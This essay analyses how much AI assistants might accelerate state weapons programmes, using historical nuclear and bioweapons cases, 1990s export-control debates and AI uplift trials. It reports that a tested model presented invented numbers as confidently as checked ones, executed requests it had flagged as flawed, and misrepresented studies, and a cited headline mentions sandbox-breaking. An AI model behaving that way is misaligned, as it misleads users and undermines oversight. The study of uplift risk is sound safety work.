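The two sides may be answering different questions. Reed and Stillman estimate how fast a competent state could go, while Hymans records how long actual states took and accepts that the purely technical problem has become easier. Suppose a badly run project takes 17 years, with seven years of necessary technical work and ten of waste. A tool that speeds up the technical work by a factor of 1.25 cuts the seven years to 5.6 and the project to 15.6, an overall speed-up factor of only 1.09. A well-run project with no waste would save the same 1.4 years but get the full 1.25.

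This split is invented, and the tool might also recover some of the waste, but it suggests that a high speed-up factor is most likely in a state whose programme was already quick. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, similarly writes that Hymans's theory implies the fastest future projects would be in advanced countries with good institutions, such as Japan or South Korea, rather than in the countries that have worried the US government most.

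Foreign technical assistance may be the closest historical parallel to giving a programme an AI tool, because it too brings in outside expertise. Hymans argues that such help greatly benefits well-managed projects but does much less for badly managed ones and can even harm them. In his example of harm, Yugoslavia, international cooperation gave scientists a route to jobs abroad, and too few were left to build a bomb when President Tito ordered one in 1974.

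Fuhrmann was unconvinced, arguing that India had clearly gained from foreign assistance and that Iraq, Libya and others would probably have done better with more of it. Hymans replied that India had unusually strong institutions for a developing country, and cited statistical work by Alexander Montgomery in support of his view. The Yugoslav mechanism would not carry over to AI, because it depended on job opportunities in Western Europe, but states would probably still need competent people to absorb advice from AI tools.

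### The Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, reaches similar conclusions about biological weapons. She compares the American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and finds that results rarely met expectations, however much the programmes spent. She attributes this to both conditions inside a programme, such as its structure and management style, and outside conditions, such as political priority, the economy and foreign help.

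The Soviet Union spent enough on its bioweapons programme. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), puts the workforce at about 65,000 people in 40 to 50 facilities. In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for the programme.

Politics caused much of the early delay in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Smithson describes how Stalin's purges killed many of the first military biologists and sent others to labour camps or secret laboratories. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by the secret police, then suppressed genetics and set back Soviet life sciences for decades. In her reply to reviewers in the 2016 roundtable, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite a 20-year head start.

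The Soviet leadership rebuilt the programme from 1971 and recruited scientists from the best universities. But the Soviet Union also joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so the work had to stay hidden. Smithson describes four levels of secrecy. New recruits had orders not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, and few people learned the full scope of their own institute's work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that staff falsified results, and that the fragmented structure kept advances at one facility from reaching the others.

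She concludes that two decades of expansion failed to produce the new kinds of weapon the leadership wanted. Smithson credits the same scientists with many laboratory achievements. Both accounts can be true, because turning a laboratory result into a working weapon takes much more work, and the later stages depended on cooperation between institutes that secrecy kept apart.

In Iraq, the regime replaced capable scientists with loyal members of the ruling party. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames the delays on violent political interference, frequent interruptions, secrecy and poor organisation. An AI tool might have made more difference there than in the Soviet Union, because the programme had discarded expertise it needed. The tool could have substituted for an expert for the underqualified staff, but it would not have made them less afraid to report a failure.

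Hymans reviewed this book too, and wondered how the Soviet programme had accomplished anything if its management was as bad as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley claimed. He suggested that the programme's size and fragmentation might have helped by letting scientists hide from Moscow, whereas Iraqi scientists could not hide from Saddam. She disagreed, replying that Soviet scientists had little autonomy and that what progress there was depended on a few facility directors and politicians who worked around the system.

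She cites South Africa as a case where autonomy did not ensure success. Its biological programme was free of political and military interference, but its director used that freedom to enrich himself. Repeated reorganisations, low priority and poor coordination hampered the American programme, even though the United States was not a dictatorship.

It also lacked anyone like Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War. Groves kept political leaders informed and supportive while the scientists worked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the project had to compete with others for money and materials despite its wartime priority. The table compares the Manhattan Project with the later phase of the Soviet biological programme.

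| Programme | Duration | Workforce | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (fast) | 3 years, from 1942 to 1945 | About 130,000 at its peak | Competition with other war projects for money and materials |
| Soviet biological programme after 1971 (slow) | About 20 years, without the new kinds of weapon it sought | About 65,000 | Secrecy, fragmented work and political interference |

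The comparison is loose, because the weapons posed different problems and one country was fighting a world war while the other was hiding a treaty violation. But both programmes had very large staffs and strong government backing, so a lack of staff or support cannot explain why one was slower.

### Could a chatbot pass on tacit knowledge?

Programmes may also have been slow because the necessary skills are hard to pass on. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice and personal contact that written instructions do not fully convey. In a 1995 paper, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons designers depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and that if design work stopped for long enough, new designers would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents.

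In the early 2000s, according to a review in the 2016 roundtable, the United States government tried to reproduce a material it had once made for its Trident missile warheads. Specialists had since retired, and the attempt ran into technical trouble and rising costs. American and Soviet biological programmes also suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams.

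Ben Ouagrham-Gormley borrows a distinction between two kinds of tacit knowledge from the sociologist Harry Collins. People could put the first kind into words, but they discover what needs saying only through direct contact. They cannot put the second kind into words, because it is unconscious or too complex, and it passes between people only through long collaboration. One example from the roundtable is a controversial biology experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and was published as an eight-page paper.

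The first argument that AI could help concerns knowledge that people could put into words. Written procedures fail partly because their writers cannot foresee every reader's problem, and a reader who gets stuck has no way to ask questions. A conversational tool can respond to a description of what went wrong, request missing details and suggest likely causes, much as an experienced colleague would by telephone. It can also draw on manuals, theses and online discussions that contain practical advice too routine for a journal article.

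Tacit knowledge may also have been a weaker barrier than historians suggest. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, a few young American physicists produced a credible bomb design on paper from public sources. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), Cross and Carus cite recent work by Brent and McKelvey, who argue that people have exaggerated how far tacit knowledge limits the danger from AI. Cross and Carus are more sceptical, and regard AI's effect as unproven, particularly for people with little or moderate skill.

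The first argument against a speed-up is that some of the knowledge a programme needs was never written down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that laboratory staff routinely modify standard procedures and rarely record the changes. A model trained on text may infer some of these changes from similar work, but it has no direct record of them. It has to rely more on guesswork for less common tasks, and a wrong answer stated with confidence can lead to a failed trial. Users also cannot tell the model about mistakes they have not noticed, whereas a mentor in the same room might see them.

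Some knowledge also belongs to a group rather than to any one member. The management scholars Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, on whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws, describe it as a network that links people with particular tasks and tools. A team knows who can fix which machine and whose measurements to trust. That helps explain why moving work to a new site caused such trouble. A general-purpose model would not have this information about a particular secret laboratory unless somebody supplied it.

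Physical work is another constraint. Cross and Carus quote a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who says that AI's usefulness depends on the stage of development and on what the people involved can already do. Repeated real-world testing remains a "pinch point", whatever AI contributes to design.

A tool that answers follow-up questions probably conveys much of the knowledge that people could put into words, but little of the rest. Its value to a state depends on who else the staff can ask. Staff in a large, open programme with experienced scientists can already get most of this help from colleagues. But Cross and Carus find that most state biological programmes had fewer than 100 staff, and even the vast Soviet one stopped its scientists from consulting the laboratory next door. In such programmes, an assistant could take the place of a missing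 colleague.

The Soviet case also shows how secrecy could limit an AI assistant's usefulness. The assistant would need information about the project to give good advice, and officials who forbade conversation between neighbours would be unlikely to give one system access to everybody's work. They might install a separate copy in each laboratory. Each scientist could then consult an assistant, but advances would still not spread from one institute to another.

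### How far to trust the record

All these explanations rest on few cases. Hymans covers 17 nuclear projects, and he and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley each examine only a handful of programmes in detail. Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries with organised biological programmes since 1900, and the Soviet one, by far the largest, is the source of much of the evidence about delay. With so few examples, nobody can cleanly separate the effects of bad management from those of poverty, weak industry or sanctions, especially since the same states often had all of them.

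The states that tried to build a bomb after 1970 also differed from those that tried earlier, which included the leading scientific powers. If most countries that could build one quickly had already done so or decided against it, the average time taken after 1970 would rise even if the work had become no harder and no state had become less efficient.

Uncertain start dates are another weakness. Hymans counts Iraq's project from 1982, while Braut-Hegghammer's history begins in 1956, when the country first explored nuclear technology. Depending on when Iraq's interest became a decision to seek a weapon, the project failed after nine years or after more than three decades, and these durations suggest quite different levels of difficulty.

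What counts as success is also unsettled. In the 2016 exchange, Hymans complained that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had not said clearly when a state has a biological weapon. She replied that the state must be able to deliver one that causes mass casualties. By that definition, the United States and the Soviet Union both succeeded, although their armed forces were dissatisfied with the results. Much of the apparent Soviet delay was therefore time spent trying to improve existing weapons.

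Averages for successful projects also suffer from survivorship bias, because they leave out every project that stopped. Adding the abandoned projects does not solve the problem. Many stopped for reasons unrelated to technical progress, so their end dates do not show how much longer the work would have taken. War interrupted Iraq's nuclear weapons work, and an Israeli air strike in 2007 hit what was apparently a Syrian reactor built for a nuclear weapons programme. The United States ended its offensive biological programme by political decision in 1969. Cross and Carus think that governments have mostly seen little use for biological weapons, and they attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to regime change.

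Secrecy distorts the surviving evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, most of what is now known about the American and Soviet biological programmes emerged after 1991. Outsiders learned very little between 1972 and 1989, when the first Soviet biological weapons scientist defected. Smithson and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both rely heavily on interviews with former participants, who can describe daily life in a programme better than any document but also have a reason to blame their superiors for its failures.

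## What computers, spreadsheets and search engines changed

State weapons programmes already use computers, spreadsheets and search engines, so these tools are part of the baseline. Past arguments about them give some idea of how much a general-purpose tool can add.

A spreadsheet keeps records and, when an engineer changes one assumption, recalculates everything that depends on it. A search engine retrieves documents, but its users have to know what to look for, judge what they find and work out how it fits together. An AI assistant can do much of both jobs. It can also combine sources, write and run software, check drafts for faults and carry out multi-step tasks.

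Suppose a town's engineers are planning a water-treatment plant. The table gives invented figures for the staff hours each task takes as the team adds one tool after another.

| Task | Paper, calculator and library | Plus a spreadsheet | Plus a search engine | Plus an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding regulations, old designs and suppliers | 300 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Calculating flows, sizes and costs | 400 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
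| Combining the findings into a plan | 300 | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Finding and correcting faults | 200 | 150 | 150 | 90 |
| Sampling the river and running a pilot plant | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,650 | 1,450 | 1,150 |

The spreadsheet saves 350 hours, mostly on calculation, and the search engine saves 200, all on finding documents. The assistant saves a further 300, half of them on combining the findings, where the older tools saved nothing. Compared with a team that already has the older tools, the assistant reduces staff hours by a factor of 1.26. Compared with a team using paper, the factor is 1.74, but a spreadsheet and a search engine could have saved 550 of the 850 hours without the assistant. None of the tools reduces the 800 hours spent at the river and the pilot plant, unless better advice means fewer pilot runs fail.

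### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known test of how much public information can help a weapons designer took place long before search engines. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists to design one without using any secret information. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever came next. Most of what outsiders know about the experiment comes from a heavily censored 1967 summary and related papers published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents.

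The laboratory chose two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None had worked on weapons. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. The weapon had to be powerful enough that a few would change a small country's foreign relations. The team could communicate with its supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a surprised expression would give something away.

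The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The team, working part-time, had its first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished a draft of its final report in December 1966, about two and a half years after starting. The work took three person-years. A hypothetical test followed in April 1967, and Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials at the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere.

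A government that wanted a weapon quickly might have needed less time than the team did. The team chose the harder of two basic kinds of weapon, partly because it found the problem more appealing, and said it could have finished the easier one much sooner. Two laboratory scientists who reviewed the design remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

The Energy Department's reviewers blacked out the conclusions, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the design would have worked. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the summary, told officials at the briefings that the experiment had succeeded. Dobson later recalled Frank saying privately that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

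The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is unconvinced. He points out that the laboratory's more detailed calculations disagreed with the team's numbers, and that its two reviewers thought confidence in the weapon's expected power was unwarranted. He adds that nothing in the declassified summary implies that anyone except the team expected the design to work as planned.

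Wellerstein wrote this before the National Security Archive published remarks from the briefings in which Frank, a senior weapons designer, did endorse the result. But Frank may have meant only that the team had produced a plausible design. The common statement that laboratory experts judged the design credible therefore goes further than the public evidence, which is one expert's general verdict and a partly legible critique that disagrees with it.

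Even so, the experiment suggests that by the 1960s a few able people could get a long way towards a paper design from a library. The team thought it had two advantages over the Manhattan Project's scientists, because it knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research to read. In an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Selden described looking up one subject after another and stumbling across useful articles. Dobson added that such information "greatly reduces the amount of preliminary experimentation" a designer would have to do.

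Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory had picked them for their ability to do independent research. This qualification is important when assessing the risk from amateurs, but less so for a state, which needs to find only three such people.

The experiment tested only design on paper, and the team produced no weapon or material for one. Wellerstein considers drawing up a design trivial compared with manufacturing. The 1967 summary estimated that production facilities would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. A plant with 300 employees uses three person-years of labour in less than four days. A state could also work on the design while it built the plant, so the design might not delay the programme.

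Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring real understanding was much harder, which is again the problem of tacit knowledge. The experiment provides a rough baseline of three person-years for a paper design, using a library and a 1960s computer. It had no second team with better or worse tools, so it can't show how much better tools speed up the work. Even an assistant that did all the design work instantly would save a state only those three person-years, and at most two and a half years of calendar time.

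According to Wellerstein, the hardest part of designing a weapon is being confident that it will work. American and Soviet designers gained that confidence from thousands of test explosions, which they used to calibrate their equations. Better access to documents would not have given the Livermore team those test results.

### The dispute over exporting powerful computers

Test data also mattered in an American dispute of the 1990s about how much powerful computers would help foreign weapons programmes. The United States had restricted computer exports since the early Cold War, and until the mid-1980s it controlled nearly all sales to communist governments. Personal computers made that impractical, because manufacturers in many countries were selling millions of them through numerous dealers. In January 1985, the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of these machines. It then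 had to decide how powerful a computer could be before its sale required a licence.

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study of that question from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that controls on powerful computers made sense only if three things were true:

- Some problems of great importance to national security cannot be solved without such computers, or only in a severely degraded form.
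- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems.
- The computers have features that make them possible to control.

To find out whether any export-control threshold could work, *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study, estimated how much computing power a buyer could get despite American controls. The buyer's own industry might make the machines, or foreign and American suppliers might have sold so many small, easily upgraded ones that nobody could keep track of them. The study put this level, below which a threshold would be ineffective, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, was the official measure of a computer's performance.

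They then looked for important military uses that needed more computing power than the lower bound. One group of research and development uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, such as detailed weather forecasting, began at about 10,000. A threshold set between the lower bound and these uses could still deny a buyer something valuable. But they expected the gap to close, with the lower bound reaching about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceeding 16,000 before the end of the decade.

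This method counts only what a computer lets a buyer do beyond what lesser machines already allow. By that standard, a supercomputer adds little to a military calculation that a cluster of office machines can do adequately, even if the supercomputer does it much better. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military uses of powerful computers were already possible, or soon would be, on machines whose sale nobody could control.

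In January 1996, the Clinton administration raised the licensing thresholds for computer exports and sorted countries into four tiers. Civilian buyers in Russia, China, India and Pakistan could import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) without a licence, while military buyers needed one above 2,000 MTOPS. The government issued 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year and only 42 in 1997. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. The purchase shows that an experienced weapons laboratory wanted the machines, but not how much time they would have saved.

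Congress asked its audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, to examine the new policy. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reviewed how the administration had reached its decision and criticised the Stanford study for presenting no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. It also criticised the study for not assessing what countries of concern could do with the machines, although that was part of the study's task. The study's main author replied that the government did not collect enough data for such an assessment. The study had estimated which machines buyers could get, but not whether they had the skill and data to use them.

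GAO's companion report, *Export Controls* (1998), records a disagreement between the Commerce and Defense departments. Commerce said that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, that many military tasks ran well enough on ordinary machines, and that access to better ones would not by itself improve a country's arms industry. Defense called powerful computing an important enabling technology for developing weapons of mass destruction. Both positions were general, and GAO found that nobody had worked out how particular countries would use the machines for missiles or for chemical, biological or conventional weapons.

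In 1998, at Congress's request, the US Energy Department studied how much powerful computers help nuclear weapons programmes. It concluded that their value depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the programme has good test data. A state building its first weapons would probably produce only simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate. India and Pakistan could make better use of powerful computers after their tests of May 1998, because they now had test results to use in their calculations. The department expected the greatest potential effect in China, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear testing. Russia, with its long testing experience, would gain less, mainly greater confidence that its existing weapons were reliable.

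According to this Energy Department assessment, a new nuclear state would gain almost nothing from a supercomputer, because it would lack the data and sophisticated designs that make one useful. A state with some test results but room for improvement would gain most. The same may be true of AI tools used for calculation. But AI assistants also explain and advise, and a new programme may need that help more than an established one, so the department's ranking does not necessarily apply to AI.

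Better computing may also have changed the quality and visibility of a weapons programme more than its speed. In a 2006 report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson note that designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules, while advanced computers help with later, more sophisticated generations. Simulating an explosion successfully also requires data from real tests. A country that has such data can conduct fewer tests, or none, which also makes its progress easier to hide.

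McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how quickly the government raised the thresholds. The table shows the levels that applied to countries such as Russia and China.

| Date | Performance above which an export needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

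By 2004, most new desktop computers performed at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many ordinary office machines would have needed an export licence under the 1996 rules. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They found it increasingly difficult to name an extremely important military use that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively and that controls could still severely hold back.

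A simpler way around the controls was to link many small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. But officials at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a supplier's software to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data around, staff had to do it by hand. A programme that built its own cluster would therefore have needed extra staff time, which theoretical performance figures don't measure.

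For an AI assistant, the lower bound is what a programme's own staff can do with an open-weight model, a search engine and the software they already have. An assessor would then look for important tasks that the staff cannot do with these tools but could do with the newest assistant. The open-weight model must be one the staff can run and use well, because the Los Alamos officials' warning about clusters also applies here.

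The Stanford method is limited as a measure of speed because it mainly sorts tasks into those a less powerful computer can do acceptably and those it cannot. It can therefore miss the effect of a tool that cuts a month's work to a day. To measure speed, the assessor would also need to time the tasks that both tools can do.

### Is an assistant only a better search engine?

An AI assistant is more than a better search engine, because it can write and run software. People who doubt that AI adds much to weapons work sometimes say otherwise, but they could more defensibly argue that an assistant helps a weapons programme only by finding information faster. If that is right, the uplift for most states is small, because their specialists already know the literature of their own field and can search for the rest.

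The Nth Country Experiment gives this view some support. Its physicists needed published research, but they combined it and did the calculations themselves. A state that employs people like them might want little from an assistant beyond the right documents. The Energy Department's view that a new nuclear state needs only personal computers also implies that help with difficult calculations would add little at that stage. An assistant has no more access than a search engine to another country's secret test results.

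But three physicists still spent three person-years turning what they read in the library into a design, and an assistant could in principle do part of that work. In the water-plant example, finding documents accounts for only 40 of the 300 hours the assistant saves. Those figures are invented, but they illustrate how a tool that searched only slightly better could still save a lot of time.

The laboratory had a rule requiring written communication because its managers thought that an expert's facial expression on hearing an idea would help the team enough to spoil the experiment. An AI assistant can read a draft and point out what looks wrong, which a search engine cannot do. Its feedback might be mistaken, and would be worth less than that of a weapons designer who had seen secret test results.

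An experiment could test whether an AI assistant helps engineers in ways other than finding information faster. Experienced engineers would plan the same harmless project in three groups, one with a search engine, one with a complete file of the relevant documents, and one with both the file and an assistant. The difference between the first two groups would measure the value of finding information, and any further gain in the third would have to come from something else. Comparing people who have an assistant with people who have only the internet cannot separate these effects, because the assistant's users might do better purely by finding things faster.

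In the water-plant figures, desk work takes 650 hours with a search engine and 550 hours when the documents are already supplied. If the AI assistant is only a better search engine, adding it to the supplied documents should leave the total at about 550 hours. If it saves as much time on the other tasks as the table assumes, the total should fall to 290 hours.

Finding the right page in a very large file is still a kind of searching, so the documents would need a good index, with the important passages marked. The researchers could also plant errors in the team's own calculations. If an assistant found these errors sooner than the engineers did, it would be giving help that no search engine could, because no published page describes a mistake in a private spreadsheet.

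## Controlled trials with novices and with expert teams

An experiment can measure uplift directly by randomly assigning people to do the same task with or without an AI tool. Researchers have run several such trials with beginners, who are easy to recruit. Trials with experts are rarer and smaller. The most striking figure from the expert trials is more than three months of work finished in 16 hours, but everyone in that exercise had the tool, so there was no control group.

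### Trials with novices

RAND, an American research institute, published one of the first controlled trials in early 2024. It randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from 2023. Gupta and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, so if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. OpenAI published a study of its GPT-4 model at about the same time, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. Both groups scored slightly higher with the model, but the gains were not statistically significant.

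In their own trial, Gupta and colleagues set criteria for material uplift in advance, and their graders did not know which group had written each plan. The graders rated some plans written with the model as equal to an expert's instructions, but good advice from a model produces no uplift if people with a search engine do about as well. The researchers confirmed material uplift for only one of the four kinds of weapon, radiological.

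All these trials graded written plans. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested laboratory work instead, with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. The main endpoint was completing the whole sequence of tasks, which 5.2 percent of the people with AI did, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. If the two groups were about the same size, four people with AI and five without it succeeded.

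With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent. Most beginners failed with or without AI, which fits the historical evidence on tacit knowledge.

A null result for novices tells us little about a funded team, because beginners may fail at something a professional does routinely. Good planning advice can't change the outcome if nobody in the trial can do the bench work, but a state laboratory has people who could act on it. Beginners also get less out of the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model released in June to a small number of vetted partners, reports that users with more chemistry expertise got more scientific capability from it.

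A positive result for novices doesn't carry over to expert teams either, because the novices may be learning things from the model that every professional already knows. An assistant that explains how to read an engineering drawing could triple the number of trainees who finish a task but save an experienced engineer no time.

### Six biologists and a crop disease

The Mythos 5 system card contains the most detailed public evidence on experts. Anthropic added corrections to it until 25 June 2026, but none concerned the results below.

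Anthropic and an outside group, Frontier Design, organised a tabletop exercise, in which participants planned but built nothing. The task was to design a complete defensive strategy for protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates took part, each paired with a specialist in using language models. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease, including two world leaders on the problem, and the other three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours and the use of Mythos 5.

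Independent experts then graded the plans. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI tools, with an average of 72.5.

Anthropic considers this exercise the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be approaching CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons and well-resourced teams. It suggests that access to the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

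If 16 hours is two working days, the average estimate implies a speed-up factor of about 36, with a range of 20 to 47.5. There are several reasons not to apply these figures to a weapons programme, where speed-ups this large would be very surprising.

### How much weight the 16 hours can bear

Only the time with AI was measured. The graders estimated the time without it by looking at the finished plans and judging how long people would have needed to write them. Assistants quickly produce long, detailed documents, and a pair of biologists working without one might have written a shorter plan that served the same purpose. In that case, the estimates would overstate the time saved, because they were for a longer document than the biologists would have written.

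The units are also unclear. Two people working for two days use four person-days of labour, so if the graders meant one person's working days, the average factor is 18 instead of 36.

No pair worked without AI, so nobody knows what the same people would have produced in 16 hours with a library and a search engine. Their plans might have been nearly as good. The missing comparison also weakens the claim that the model removed the specialists' advantage, because nobody measured that advantage without the model, and it may have been small in a two-day exercise on a broad planning problem.

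Six pairs are too few to rank reliably. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take both of the top two places one time in five by chance. The language-model specialists could also account for some of the difference, since a skilled partner gave a biologist an advantage unrelated to biology.

Finally, nobody carried out any of the plans. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't test whether the biological designs the model produced in its evaluations would work. An expert reader can find errors in a plan, but the historical programmes lost much of their time to problems that appeared only when people tried to build something.

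Even if the estimate is exactly right, it covers only one plan. At 21 working days a month, 72.5 days is about three and a half months. If the rest of the invented 120-month programme used earlier were waiting for that plan, producing it in two days would save about 3.4 months and speed up the programme by a factor of 1.03.

### Trials on weapons planning

Anthropic also ran two uplift trials on harmful scenarios, using an earlier version of Mythos 5 without its safeguards. In the biological trial, five teams each consisted of a biologist with a doctorate, an operations specialist and a skilled user of language models. In the chemical trial, ten chemists with doctorates worked individually, seven with the model and three with only the internet.

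The biological teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but this was their own impression, and Anthropic describes no comparison group for them. When reviewers tested the plans for weaknesses, they found critical gaps in every one. A state programme loses much less from a gap found on paper than from one found in a failed trial, so a plan with gaps can still save time if the programme has people who can spot them.

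All five teams also chose to pursue the same kind of weapon. If the model's output led them to that choice, a state would gain less from funding parallel teams that all consult the same model.

Of Anthropic's Mythos 5 exercises, only the chemical trial included a group without the model. The chemists with the model did better than this group, which had only the internet. Anthropic calls the uplift significant, but the internet-only group had three people, so one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the result. The plans were plausible on paper but had problems of scale that the model could not solve.

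The participants in these trials had doctorates, but Anthropic describes them as non-experts because weapons were not their field. They resemble the first recruits to a new programme more than the staff of an established one.

Panels of specialists, some recruited by the consultancy Deloitte, also tried the model, without a comparison group. They called it a "force-multiplier" for the speed and breadth of expert research, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. A state that can afford consultants may save little more than money or the weeks it takes to find one.

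The specialists also found faults that would reduce the time saved. The model produced optimistic plans and withdrew them when challenged. It identified flaws in a request but carried it out anyway. In the chemical tests, it presented numbers with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them. Users could tell the difference only by redoing the calculations, which would leave very little time saved.

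Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, mainly because it rarely produced novel ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. The company called this decision much less clear than for earlier models, and said the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the risk from novel weapons as low and broadly similar to that in its February risk report, though with substantial uncertainty.

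This conclusion matters because it is directly about speeding up expert teams, and because it comes from a company with a commercial reason to play down the danger. But it is a judgement with no estimate of the size of the effect, so "accelerate" could mean finishing two months sooner or five years sooner. The claim about chances of success has less evidence behind it than the claim about speed, because no trial followed a plan far enough for it to succeed or fail.

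Anthropic discounts the results because, it says, AI tools tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, an effect it knows best from software engineering. It adds that getting the most from a model still takes considerable skill in both the science and the use of language models. A rich state can hire people with these skills, so the need for such skill hinders states less than it hinders amateurs.

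### Newer models, smaller estimates

Frontier Design repeated the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reports the outcome. Five biologists took part this time, two specialists and three generalists, each again paired with a language-model specialist for 16 hours.

The specialists did slightly better than the generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist pair beat one specialist pair on every measure. Frontier Design thinks, and Anthropic agrees, that generalists largely closed the gap but specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical details, such as a trade-off in the proposed design that the model had not flagged.

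The change in order from June to September is about what one would expect from groups this small. Together, the two exercises suggest that a generalist with a strong model can write a plan that experts find hard to distinguish from a specialist's, which is evidence that the model can partly replace expertise. They provide little evidence of how much the model speeds up a specialist, which is what matters to a state that already employs specialists.

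Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without Mythos 5.1. This probably means only that 16 hours was a tight limit, because a person can sincerely call a task impossible in two days whether it would have taken four days or four months without the model.

Anthropic also asked weapons-defence specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, defined as help that "saves expert meaningful time" and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which matches the scale's description of a 3, and the third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, which means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer.

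The scale measures the kind of help more than the time it saves. An assistant that did a team's routine calculations in an hour instead of a month would score 2, and one that supplied a single rare insight would score 4, but the scores don't show which assistant would help the team finish sooner.

The testers also found that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while others built on them. This gives an expert team an advantage that novice trials can't measure. But Mythos 5.1 sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published studies. Catching that mistake takes familiarity with the field, so experts still had to spend time checking.

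The newest result concerns Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November and limits to organisations that pass its vetting (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Frontier Design was among the outside groups that tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

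The system card for Mythos 5.2 describes two new scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, a model Anthropic released in September. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.

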